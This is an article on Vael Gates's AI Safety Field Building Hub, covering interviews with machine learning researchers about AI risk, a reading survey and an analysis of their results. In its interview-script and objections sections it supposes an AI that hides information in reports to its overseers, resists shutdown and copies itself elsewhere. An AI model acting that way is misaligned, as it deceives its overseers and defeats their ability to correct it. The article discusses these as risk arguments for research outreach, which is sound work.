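# The AI Safety Field Building Hub: Vael Gates's outreach to machine learning researchers

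## What the Hub was and what it set out to do

The AI Safety Field Building Hub was a small project that tried to interest established machine learning researchers in AI alignment. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, ran it from July 2022 to February 2023, mainly with money from the FTX Future Fund, a cryptocurrency exchange's charitable fund. *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (Gates, 2023) lists its main products: a website with 83 transcripts of interviews with AI researchers, a quantitative analysis of all 97 interviews in the series, an interactive guide to the arguments raised in them, and a pilot survey in which 28 researchers read and rated introductory texts on AI safety.

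AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, especially systems more capable than today's. Gates (2022) illustrated it with a boat-racing video game in the talk *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*. The designers wanted the boat to win races, but they trained it to earn points, and it learned to circle in one corner of the course, collecting bonuses that kept reappearing. Gates expected such mismatches to become harder to avoid as systems grow more general and act in the real world, because human values are hard to write down and differ between people and periods. AI safety is a broader term that also covers nearer-term problems such as robustness.

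Field building is work that brings people, money and standing into a research field, as distinct from doing the research. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as a family of interventions for "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. A field builder might teach a course, run a conference workshop, maintain a website or, as Gates did, email researchers to ask for an hour-long conversation. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of them have chosen to focus on the risks of advanced AI. Gates wrote for this audience and hoped to hire from it, but most of the researchers Gates wanted to reach were not part of it.

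Gates found these researchers through conference papers. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals, and the three largest, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, peer-review submissions. An accepted paper is therefore decent evidence that its authors are doing research now, and anyone can draw a sample from the published author lists. Gates's interview invitations described participants as "productive and active AI researchers", judged by their submissions to major conferences. A paper is poor evidence of seniority, though, and most of the people Gates interviewed were graduate students in the later years of their programs.

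### The interviews came first

Gates earned a doctorate in neuroscience at UC Berkeley in 2021, specialising in computational models of how people collaborate. By June of that year, they were planning an ethnography of AI researchers to study how they understood risk, according to *Vael Gates* (2021), a profile on the website of Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

Gates held the interviews in February and early March 2022, nearly five months before announcing the Hub. In May they published the first 11 transcripts in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) and wrote that the other 86 would stay private because they belonged to a study under university ethics review. The Hub later released 72 of those 86, anonymised and with the interviewees' permission, bringing the total to 83. The Hub's contribution was therefore to finish the analysis and make the material public. Gates noted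 in the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* that any change of mind the conversations produced should not be credited to the Hub.

In July 2022, Gates explained their choice of this work in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (2022). They had spent about five years looking for a way to contribute as a social scientist before finding community building, their term there for much the same activity as field building. They liked that it was flexible and close to their interest in understanding people. They also warned that it could become a pyramid scheme, with recruiters bringing in more recruiters and nobody doing the research. Their safeguard was to track how many people went into technical safety work because of them, asking whether each person would have done so anyway and how much sooner they did so because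 of Gates.

### The announcement and its terms

On 28 July 2022, eight days after that post, Gates published *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub*. Gates argued that effective altruists who wanted to do field building had little of the support available to those who wanted to do alignment research. Aspiring alignment researchers could apply to several programmes that supplied mentors, funding and project ideas, including SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and AI Safety Camp. People who wanted to do field building had to guess which projects were promising, or invent one, and then find collaborators and persuade a funder despite having no track record.

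The shortage has continued since the Hub ended. In its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), the career advice charity 80,000 Hours still found few programmes for training field builders. It cited an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations in the area, that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in all non-research work. Since non-research work includes policy and journalism, the number training as field builders is presumably well below 300.

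Gates proposed to fill the gap by hiring contractors for particular projects and mentoring them. The initial contracts were remote and lasted two months. Gates could then renew the contract, or help a contractor who had taken charge of a project find separate funding for it. Pay was about $30 to $40 an hour, or $60,000 to $80,000 a year, negotiable upwards, and Gates wanted at least ten hours a week for eight weeks from most people. Applicants filled in a form, and those who got further had a video interview and a trial task. Applicants also needed to have read, or have a plan to read, the main texts of a standard introductory course on technical AI safety. Anyone could nominate a candidate for a $200 bounty.

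The Hub was also meant to serve other organisations. Gates invited effective altruist groups to send in field-building projects they had no capacity to run, preferably ones that could do little harm if they went wrong and needed no special privacy.

### Why established researchers

Most outreach about AI risk at the time went to students. Gates aimed at people already working in academia and industry, and gave the reasons in a short theory of impact:

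1. The goal is to get more very talented people into alignment research, and the shortage is most neglected at PhD level and above.
2. People at that stage are less willing to change careers than college students are, unless there is a good deal of support for the move.
3. Much of that support has to come from the field they already work in, in the form of norms, prestige and chances of promotion that favour safety research.
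4. Those incentives will shift only if AI researchers in general take the arguments about safety more seriously.

By this reasoning, a conversation can be worth having even with someone who will never work on alignment, because that person reviews papers, advises students, and may one day sit on a hiring committee.

Gates described these as intuitions and gave no figures for them. The first two steps are easy to believe, since a researcher with a publication record in one subfield gives up far more by moving than an undergraduate does. It is harder to believe that separate conversations could change the norms of a whole field, at least at the Hub's scale. NeurIPS alone has thousands of authors a year, and Gates had spoken to fewer than a hundred people. Gates saw this too, and described much of the Hub's work as preliminary and small-scale, but said it might prepare the way for larger outreach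 if it went well. The theory therefore depended on reaching many more researchers, which would require people other than Gates to hold the conversations.

Gates thought that outreach to researchers carried more risk when done badly than outreach to students, and that the culture was substantially different. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which gives the fuller reasoning, Gates worried that young effective altruists pictured researchers as "a crowd of young, influenceable proto-EAs". Gates argued that people established in their careers have more developed views of the world and will change them only through a real dialogue tailored to the individual. Gates compared the interviewer to a therapist, because the relationship affects how open the other person is, regardless of the quality of the arguments. Gates attributed their own success partly to friendliness and a decent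 command of the subject, and partly to status markers such as the Stanford post.

These reasons explain why senior researchers are harder to persuade, but not why a failed attempt would do damage. The theory of impact suggests a reason, although Gates did not state it. If the aim is to raise the standing of safety research within the field, a clumsy pitch to a professor may also lower it among that professor's colleagues and students, whereas a clumsy pitch to an undergraduate probably loses one recruit. 80,000 Hours gave another reason in 2026, that the most capable people may be easier to put off because they have high standards and good alternatives. It also judged that people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but conceded that those who never get involved are hard to survey. Nobody has measured the risk, so Gates's caution rested on judgement.

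Gates warned applicants that several of the leading projects could do significant harm, and that Gates would therefore be restrictive in hiring and training. On lower-risk projects, a contractor might take over completely after some close coordination at the start. On the riskier ones, Gates was more inclined to keep people part-time and supervise them, indefinitely if necessary.

### The projects and what became of them

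Only two of the planned projects produced results, and both were already under way when Gates announced the Hub. One was the analysis of the interview transcripts. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang labelled passages so that similar answers could be counted, Maheen Shermohammed carried out the quantitative analysis, Lukas Trötzmüller wrote the interactive guide, and Michael Keenan led the building of the website. Gates had thought the work might lead to an academic publication, but described what the Hub put out as closer to research without peer review.

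The other was a plan to send AI researchers the existing arguments about AI risk and invite their criticism. With Collin Burns, Gates turned it into the pilot survey, which took about five hours of reading and questions, and published part of the results as *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). Contractors prepared background documents for the survey, though only some of the material was used. Kelsey Theriault summarised forecasts of when very general AI might arrive and collected counterarguments to AI safety with replies to them, and Austin Witte compiled a list of alignment organisations.

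Gates named fifteen people who worked on data, copyediting and operations during the six-month project, including several mentioned above. Much of the work was piecemeal, and Gates did a large share of the writing, analysis and administration as well as the hiring.

Several projects on the list came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. They included running informal gatherings and workshops on safety at the major AI conferences, and translating safety papers into Chinese. Gates referred some people to the Center but took on none of its projects. Gates stayed interested in China for longer, and spoke to many of the people involved in AI safety there. They seemed tentatively interested in a Chinese version of the survey, but Gates wanted a better survey first, and the Hub closed before one existed.

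Gates had also offered to help with field building inside OpenAI and DeepMind, perhaps by handling logistics, but admitted to not knowing what such efforts involved. After asking around, Gates concluded that the companies mostly needed insiders for this work and that an outsider could play only a small part. Gates also hoped for a full-length feature film about AI safety and talked to several people who were trying to make films, but thought none of them was pursuing anything on that scale. Gates saw no clear way to contribute and dropped the idea.

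The remaining project, at the top of the list, was for people other than Gates to hold one-on-one conversations with researchers. Gates had reasons to think that they personally were unusually well suited to such conversations, and wanted to test whether less senior academics could do them well with training and under a respectable banner. Candidates needed to be friendly, tactful about status and very well informed, and preferably to have academic or industry credentials of their own. Gates called this the riskiest project and said they would not be surprised to decide quickly that it was a bad idea.

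The test never took place. Gates found a couple of promising candidates, but nothing was firmly under way when the Hub closed. A variant that would have paired alignment researchers with other AI researchers for one-on-one talks was only preliminarily planned, for lack of time. Gates, an introvert who found interviewing tiring, did not do another round of interviews themselves. The theory of impact required many people who could hold these conversations well, and it was still unknown at the Hub's close whether anyone besides Gates could do so.

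## What 97 researchers said in interviews

Gates conducted all 97 interviews, about three a day, between 2 February and 4 March 2022. Each took 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom, and Gates paid the interviewees. Gates found 92 of them through the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS or ICML. The other five were experts, mostly senior researchers, whom Gates approached on informal recommendation. These five had thought about alignment far more than the rest.

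### Who agreed to talk

According to *Interviews*, a page of the Hub's website, Gates picked the 92 at random. However, Gates recalled in a comment on the first transcripts that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded, which would mean more than 1,800 emails for 92 interviews. Gates thought the low response rate had skewed the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money.

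The email read like an ordinary request to take part in an academic study. It gave two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about the attitudes researchers would like their colleagues to have. Gates left out AI safety and the risks of advanced AI to avoid attracting people who already cared about them.

Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men (90%), and the median age was 30, estimated from the year each person finished an undergraduate degree. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, though only 27 had earned their first degree there. Sixty-six (68%) worked only in academia and 21 only in industry. The largest group was the 38 PhD students, and only three interviewees were full professors. PhD and master's students together made up 43 of the 97, although Gates (2022) said in a talk that June that most of the interviewees were upper-level graduate students.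 Half of those who had a doctorate or were working on one had started it within about the previous six years. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about the senior people who hire and promote, on whom the Hub's theory of impact partly relied.

### The script

Gates began with easy questions about what excited and worried the interviewee most about AI, and what the world would look like in at least 50 years. Most people had never thought that far ahead, and many told Gates that the second question was very hard.

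Gates then asked three core questions about a hypothetical AI general enough to replace all current human jobs, so that there could be a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI". Gates used "AGI" as a loose label for such systems. Gates pointed out that deep learning had gone in about ten years from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to GPT-3, a language model that could translate, write some code and do some mathematics. Gates suggested that with continued money, talent and hardware improvements, systems might eventually become very general, perhaps after a change of paradigm. The first question was whether this would ever happen and, if so, when.

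The second question was about alignment. Gates imagined telling the CEO AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Gates said researchers already struggled to turn human values and intentions into mathematics that a system can optimise, and might continue to. Gates then asked what the interviewee thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, "and this is dangerous".

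The third question, on instrumental incentives, continued the story. The CEO AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. Its training requires human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it gives them one that leaves things out. Gates stressed that nobody had built a survival instinct into the AI, which avoids interference only because interference gets in the way of its goal. Gates asked the researchers to assess the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, which again ended with "and this is dangerous."

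That ending gave each claim two parts. An interviewee could accept that a system would miss its designers' intentions and still deny that much harm would follow, and an answer of "valid" or "invalid" cannot record that partial agreement. When Gates put the same questions to the audience of the June talk, one person typed that they agreed about the incentive but were unsure of the danger.

Later, if there was time, the interviewer asked about policy, colleagues and the public, whether the interviewee had heard of AI safety or AI alignment, and whether they would consider working on alignment. Some interviews never reached the third core question because the first two took so long.

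Gates argued back during the interviews, and often had what they called a healthy back-and-forth. The friendliness and insider standing described earlier mattered because a researcher had to put up with a stranger disputing their views for most of an hour. Insider standing did not require a Stanford post. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suggested that a graduate student or a colleague might have enough of it, or even an undergraduate working under a professor at the same university. Gates also found that the conversations exposed gaps in their own understanding. The arguing complicates any count of the answers, since a view voiced late in an interview may partly reflect what Gates had said earlier.

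### What they answered

Seventy-three of the 97 (75%) said at some point that AGI would come. Of these, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% put it 50 to 200 years away, 18% put it further off, and 28% gave a very wide range. The percentages total more than 100 because some people gave more than one answer. Twenty-one people said only that AGI would never happen, most often because they could not see it coming from current progress. Others thought it would require a body, human creativity, or a full understanding of the brain. Gates answered the creativity argument by saying that evolution had produced humans and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution.

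Nine people said both that AGI would never come and that it might come by some date. The Hub's team checked four of these transcripts and found that people gave the date later in the conversation, so at least some of them probably changed their minds as they talked.

These answers predate ChatGPT and even the large models of April and May 2022, which Gates thought had strengthened the case for early AGI. In a talk, Gates presented them alongside a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, who had asked authors from the same two conferences similar questions. The median of the 352 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within about 45 years. Gates's interviewees look more sceptical, since only 23 of the 97 named a date within 50 years. The comparison is loose, because someone who puts the chance at 50% in 45 years could reasonably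 have told Gates "50 to 200 years", or given a wide range. Grace's respondents also gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Gates did not ask for this probability, so the interviews cannot show whether it had changed.

A later study, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), reports 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts and lists Gates's series as similar work. Unlike Gates's series, it aimed to find out which beliefs the safety community shares and which it disputes. Gates mostly spoke to people outside that community, so the two sets of answers are more complementary than comparable.

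Of Gates's interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Those who had heard a term could not always define it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tended to know about alignment. Some others had seen it on Twitter or had a colleague who worked on it, but people in start-ups and applied work often had not heard of it.

Only 55 of the 97 researchers have a recorded answer on whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three were already doing such work. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or have a specific research question or some incentive. People who declined mostly said that they had other priorities and skills, or that they were not close enough to the forefront of AI to be useful. Some wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems first. The 13 make up 24% of the 55, which is too high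 an estimate for researchers in general. To spare people frustration, Gates tended not to ask those who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come, and they were presumably the least likely to say yes.

Forty-one researchers answered the question about their colleagues. Eighteen wanted their colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, which is somewhat encouraging for the Hub's hope of changing the field's norms, though they often meant the ethics and safety of present-day systems. Thirteen said AI was overhyped.

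### How many accepted the arguments

In the Hub's analysis, 55 of the 95 people who answered (58%) accepted the alignment argument. This figure depends on how mixed responses were counted. One transcript could carry several of Huang's labels, including both "valid" and "invalid". For most comparisons, Shermohammed counted anyone who had ever called the argument valid as "valid", whatever else they said.

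The other published counts show how much the rule matters. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, but only 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 called it both. Subtracting those 18 from the 55 who called it valid at some point leaves at most 37 people, or 39%, who consistently called it valid. The same arithmetic works for instrumental incentives.

| | Alignment argument | Instrumental incentives argument |
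|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at least once | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at least once | 58 | 51 |
| Never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| Said both (minimum) | 18 | 15 |
| Only ever called it valid (maximum) | 37 (39%) | 40 (44%) |

Both ways of counting are defensible. The first rule correctly counts someone who starts out dismissive and ends up agreeing as having accepted the argument. But it also counts someone who moved the other way, and the published totals do not show which view came last. The safest summary is that somewhat more than half of those who answered found each argument valid at some point in a conversation with someone who believed it, and well under half did so without also rejecting it.

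In the full count, researchers agreed with the instrumental incentives argument roughly as often as the alignment argument. Gates had said in the talk that they were much less agreeable about instrumental incentives. Gates may have been remembering how strongly people objected, which the tags can't measure.

More than four fifths of researchers in near-term safety and related subjects called the alignment argument valid at some point, compared with fewer than half of those in computer vision or natural language processing. Each of these figures is based on about 20 people at most. People who accepted either argument usually also expected AGI, but many who expected AGI did not accept the arguments.

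All the numbers have two weaknesses. Gates sometimes decided whether to ask a question based on how interested the interviewee seemed, so the missing answers are not missing at random. The tagging was also rough. Huang did most of it, with occasional help and corrections from Gates, but nobody tagged blind and Gates did not check every tag.

### The objections and the replies

Many researchers thought that alignment problems would be solved in the normal course of making AI better. This was the most common kind of objection to the alignment argument, although the tag for it covered a wide mix of remarks. Gates found the idea confusing. Gates accepted that researchers might keep getting better at alignment, but doubted that companies had the economic incentive to finish the work.

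Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, so a misaligned AI would not necessarily be worse than a bad or selfish person. Gates answered that most people have far less power than a very advanced AI might have, and that humans have similarities in biology and culture that machines might not share. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI agents remain unconstrained by the social norms and institutions that surround people. This seems the better reply. People are often badly aligned with one another but live together tolerably well because of courts, reputations and employers, so the comparison is reassuring only if something similar constrains machines.

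A third group said that perfect alignment is not needed. Gates's talk is weakest on this point. Gates moved from a system that is "not perfectly aligned" to one with a reason to work against humans, without saying how large the imperfection would have to be. Someone who thinks small errors have small consequences has little reason to accept that step.

Interviewees also said that designers would not choose such a bad objective, or that they would test a system and fix it before release. Gates had included the question about instrumental incentives partly to answer the testing objection. Trial and error works if a faulty system lets people correct it, but designers may get only one attempt if the system has a reason to prevent correction.

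The most common objections to this second argument were that nobody would design the loss function (the quantity a model is trained to minimize) that way, and that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. Gates replied to the first that the incentive does not have to be designed in, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a robot sent for coffee "can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Gates agreed that oversight was key, but thought that a system able to out-think its overseer might also deceive that overseer. Some interviewees proposed physically stopping the machine, and Gates answered that it could foresee this and copy itself elsewhere. Others proposed not telling the machine that it could be shut down, but Gates expected it to work that out.

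The coffee example is a persuasive argument that a system with a goal has some reason to keep running, but it does not show that this reason would outweigh everything else, or that the system would go on to gather power over people. The instrumental convergence thesis is the general claim that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reason to pursue the same few intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of its leading defences establishes one. The interviewees who resisted the argument seldom put it in these terms, but they doubted a step that philosophers still dispute.

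Gates was most sympathetic to people who said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Gates observed that somebody worrying about AI in the 1950s could have done little without knowing about deep learning. Whether the objection succeeds depends on when AGI arrives, and Gates thought it might be only 10 to 40 years away. In June 2022, Gates also granted that no system at the time showed these instrumental incentives. Interviewees who wanted a current example could therefore be offered little beyond cases such as the boat race, which illustrate only the alignment argument.

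Some researchers accepted that advanced AI carried risks but considered other risks more serious. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought AGI less dangerous than other large-scale threats. Russia invaded Ukraine during the period of the interviews, and Gates believed this had influenced some of the answers.

Several of these positions remain popular. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) chose three arguments they believed were cited most often outside academic writing. One of them, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, resembles the interviewees' confidence in testing and oversight. Another, the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes.

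### The website and the transcripts

Trötzmüller's interactive guide, on the Hub's website AI Risk Discussions, has five chapters: when generally capable AI will arrive, the alignment problem, instrumental incentives, how AI might be dangerous, and pursuing safety work. Each opens with an argument, and readers say whether they agree. Those who disagree can pick an objection from a list, read a page of counterarguments and mark whether they are plausible, except in the chapter on dangers, which has no counterarguments. At the end, readers can compare their answers with the average visitor's. Most of the material came from Gates's interviews, but Trötzmüller also drew on 22 of his own with effective altruists chosen for their scepticism about AI risk.

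Both had doubts about the result. Trötzmüller thought that parts of the argument needed more rigour. They also wondered whether readers who pick an objection and get a long rebuttal might hold to it more firmly. That worry fits what Gates had said about dialogue, since readers cannot correct a web page that misinterprets their objection.

The launch post, *“AI Risk Discussions” website*, describes the site as something to forward to technical researchers. The site brought together the guide, Shermohammed's report, a page of resources and the transcripts. An archived copy on GitHub Pages preserves the report and the list of materials, including a document that pairs tags with sample quotations, so readers can check what a label such as "invalid" covered.

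The first 11 transcripts were slightly misleading because they included all five of the recommended experts. One reader concluded from them that many AI researchers knew the arguments about AI risk well. Gates answered that most of the conference authors had not thought much about the distant future or heard of alignment. Some disagreements in the transcripts were technical. In one, the interviewee described GPT-3 as a jumble of personalities taken from the internet, and questioned whether any one of them could carry out a plan while the others interfered. Readers replied that developers would make later systems more coherent because coherent systems are more useful.

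Two of these 11 interviewees, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, later let Gates publish their interviews under their own names. Gates had to ask permission before releasing any of the others, and emailed the remaining 86 people on 29 July 2022, the day after announcing the Hub. Eighty-two replied, and 72 agreed. In the same email, Gates asked whether the interview had changed what they believed or what they did at work.

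## What the outreach changed, by the researchers' own account

In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees for permission to publish their transcripts. In the same email, Gates asked them to answer yes or no to whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

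Gates published no margins of error. If the 82 are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 41 to 62% for lasting effects and 9 to 24% for new actions. These intervals allow only for chance, and the sample was far from random, since few of the researchers Gates first wrote to had agreed to talk. Gates also left 11 people out of the follow-up, including all five recommended experts, who presumably had the least to learn. Even if everyone who gave no answer had said no, 43% of the 97 would have reported a lasting effect and 12% a new action.

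### What a "yes" can show

Of the 47 people who had called the alignment argument valid during the interview, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with 21 of the other 35 (60%). Shermohammed thought this meant that even unconvinced people had found the discussion interesting. That is plausible, but some of them may have become more confident that the argument was wrong, which would also count as a lasting effect.

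There was also no comparison group. Large models came out in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the email, so a researcher whose views changed that spring could easily have given the interview too much or too little credit. Gates could have addressed this by interviewing a random half of the volunteers in February, asking all the volunteers in July what they believed about AI risk, and interviewing the other half in the autumn.

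People are also poor judges of what has changed their minds. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) tested the standard polling question of whether a piece of news makes someone more or less likely to support a politician or policy. In one experiment, American participants read about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. They also showed the accusation to a random half of another group and compared how much each half supported Cornish. The accusation made almost no difference to Democrats' support but lowered Republicans' support by two points on a seven-point scale.

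Their explanation is that people often answer a question about change by saying how they feel now. Democrats disliked Cornish and used the question to say so. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the direct question gave the opposite sign to the experiment, a count that the paper's later *Errata* left unchanged. Asking people for their present view, and then for the view they would have held without the information, gave the opposite sign in only three.

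Gates's question about beliefs has the same weakness. Interviewees who had enjoyed the conversation, or who now found AI risk interesting, might have said yes to convey that, especially since they were replying to the person who had interviewed and paid them. The bias may have been smaller than in the political polls, because few machine learning researchers in 2022 had taken a side on alignment, and Graham and Coppock found less bias among people without a party. Even so, 51% is probably an overestimate of the share of interviewees whose beliefs the interviews changed.

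The question about new actions is harder to answer loosely, since a person who says yes should have an action in mind. But the email did not ask what the action was, so starting a project and mentioning alignment to a colleague could both count. Some interviewees added notes, and a few who answered no mentioned projects or decisions, which suggests that they counted only fairly substantial actions. The 12 yes answers are the best evidence that the interviews affected anyone's work, but what those interviewees did is unknown.

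### Who was affected

Gates wanted to know whether a field builder could tell in advance which conversations would be worthwhile. They spent more than 40 hours on the question and published the conclusions in February 2023 as *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*.

Only one interview answer was much help in predicting who would report a lasting effect months later. Gates had asked some interviewees, mostly in the later interviews, whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. Those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect. Among the 50 people with both answers, the correlation was 0.49, measured by Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings are unrelated. Gates concluded that the question is worth asking at the end of a conversation.

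The two answers are not independent evidence, though, because each person gave both to the same interviewer, and someone inclined to be polite would say yes twice. The question was also an imperfect guide to lasting effects. Of the 19 people who had said no and later answered the follow-up, 37% reported a lasting effect, though none of them reported a new action. The 24 are 41% of those with an answer, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so the true share was lower.

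Neither a researcher's AGI timeline nor their agreement with the arguments usefully predicted an effect. Researchers who had called the alignment argument valid reported new actions about twice as often as everyone else (9 of 47 against 3 of 35), but those who had called the instrumental incentives argument valid reported them less often (5 of 46 against 7 of 36). Both differences are probably due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why accepting one argument would make people act and accepting the other would stop them.

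Thirteen people had expressed interest in working on alignment, and none of the 11 who answered the follow-up reported a new action. Of the 28 who had declined to work on alignment and answered the follow-up, seven reported a new action. At that rate, about three of the 11 would have done so. With so few people, the difference could be luck. If everyone had the same 15% chance of acting, there would be about a one in six chance that nobody in a group of 11 acted. But the result is a reason not to count people who express interest as recruits. Almost all of the 12 people who reported an action had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, so the conversations may have had the most effect on people who were new to the subject.

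Gates also looked at who had accepted the arguments. Agreement with both was more common at higher-ranked universities (rho = −0.37 among 67 people, negative because a lower number means a better rank). People who accepted both also had a higher average h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work. If this pattern is real, it is encouraging for the Hub, whose theory of impact depended on prestigious people taking safety seriously.

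The university result (p = 0.002) may be due to chance. Gates noted that they had not corrected any of these correlations for multiple comparisons. The Hub's analysis compared dozens of personal characteristics with about a dozen answers, more than 350 pairs, and about one pair in 20 would pass the usual significance test by chance alone. The strictest common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs. The university result is not significant after that correction, but the link between changing one's mind and a lasting effect (p = 0.0004) is, because it came from a separate table that had only nine variables and so had fewer pairs.

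People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) later found a similar pattern in a survey of 111 AI experts, which used statements drawn from the objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Field concluded that communication should start with the basic concepts. That would help if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, but people who find the arguments implausible also have less reason to read about them.

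Gates suspected that many researchers, when asked about working on alignment, had heard the question as whether they had room for a project related to their existing research, given their own idea of what alignment meant. Some thought it meant ethics. Gates therefore advised field builders to offer concrete problems close to a researcher's current work, which the researcher could take on without abandoning a research programme. Gates admitted that the 13 interested people's failure to act was some evidence against this reading. The advice is still sensible, because an hour of general argument gave those 13 little of what they had said they would need first.

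### The reading survey

Reading lists are much easier to scale than interviews, which each take an hour of a skilled person's time. For the Hub's pilot survey, Gates and Collin Burns randomly selected researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021, and paid them to read or watch introductory material on AI safety and answer questions about it. The survey took about five hours, and 28 people completed it.

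Everyone received the same eight rated items, with the authors' names on them, in the same order. Russell and Bowman came first as a concise overview, followed by Steinhardt, Carlsmith, Cotra, Christiano, Gates and Schulman. Participants rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, each on a scale from 1 to 7. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* combines the three ratings into this ranking, from most to least preferred:

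1. "More Is Different for AI", the opening posts of a blog series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt
2. "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI", Gates's own talk about the interviews
3. "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns", an article by Sam Bowman, who works on natural language processing (NLP)
4. "Frequent arguments about alignment", by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI
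5. "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short piece by Stuart Russell
6. "Current work in AI Alignment", a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano
7. "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy
8. "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith

Gates and Burns treated second and third place as roughly equal, and fourth and fifth place as roughly equal too. Results differed slightly across the three separate scales. Participants found Cotra's essay about as informative as Schulman's and Russell's, but agreed with it less. Carlsmith's talk scored poorly on all three scales.

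In their written answers, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and wanted the material to be "realistic" rather than "speculative".

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written for a machine learning audience, usually by machine learning researchers. Effective altruists tended to like the bottom three items, and Gates and Burns thought they were great too. The pair suggested that such favourites may not work well for machine learning researchers, and asked for more published papers, short technical primers and lists of problems that researchers could start on immediately.

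### How far to trust the ranking

The order of the top two items means little. Participants rated how much they liked each item, giving Steinhardt an average of 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader of the post calculated that if the two were equally popular, a gap at least this large would arise about 29% of the time (p = 0.29). The calculation treats the ratings as if they came from two separate groups, but the same people rated both items, so a test that paired each person's ratings might give a different figure. Gates replied that they would not have expected the difference to be significant. They had considered a fuller analysis of all three scales but could not work out how to handle the repeated ratings, and they published summary statistics along with the raw data.

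The gap between the highest and lowest ratings is more believable, but even that is uncertain because everyone read the pieces in the same order. Another reader pointed out that newcomers may react differently to Carlsmith's argument if they read it first rather than last, and that this could affect how they rate everything else. Participants reached Carlsmith after about an hour of reading, right after the Steinhardt posts they liked best. Shuffling the order for each person would have removed the problem.

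The second place of Gates's talk also calls for some caution, because Gates's name appeared throughout the survey and participants were emailing Gates and had not yet been paid. Gates doubted that this mattered much, because people seemed happy to be critical and their comments on the talk were mostly about its content. The talk also had a unique advantage because it reported the views of researchers much like the participants and answered their objections.

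It is even harder to say why some items did better, because Steinhardt's posts differ from Carlsmith's talk in author, style, audience and subject, and eight items are too few to separate these factors. One reader proposed swapping the authors' names to see how much of the preference was for high-status researchers. Gates agreed that status was important but did not expect to have the time, money or access to researchers to test this.

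### Two objections from readers

Several readers thought the popular items were popular because they were less demanding of the audience. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that the danger is real. A researcher could like the posts, agree with them and carry on as before. Gates accepted that the items differed in content as well as presentation, and that the write-up should have made this clearer. Gates thought it was an open question how much researchers need to think about existential risk to do useful alignment work, and said they had no data on what people thought after reading each item.

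Gates's talk is a partial counterexample, since it is about alignment and existential risk throughout and still came second. But the objection is a good one, because an uncontroversial article about something else could score highly on liking, agreement and informativeness without being persuasive.

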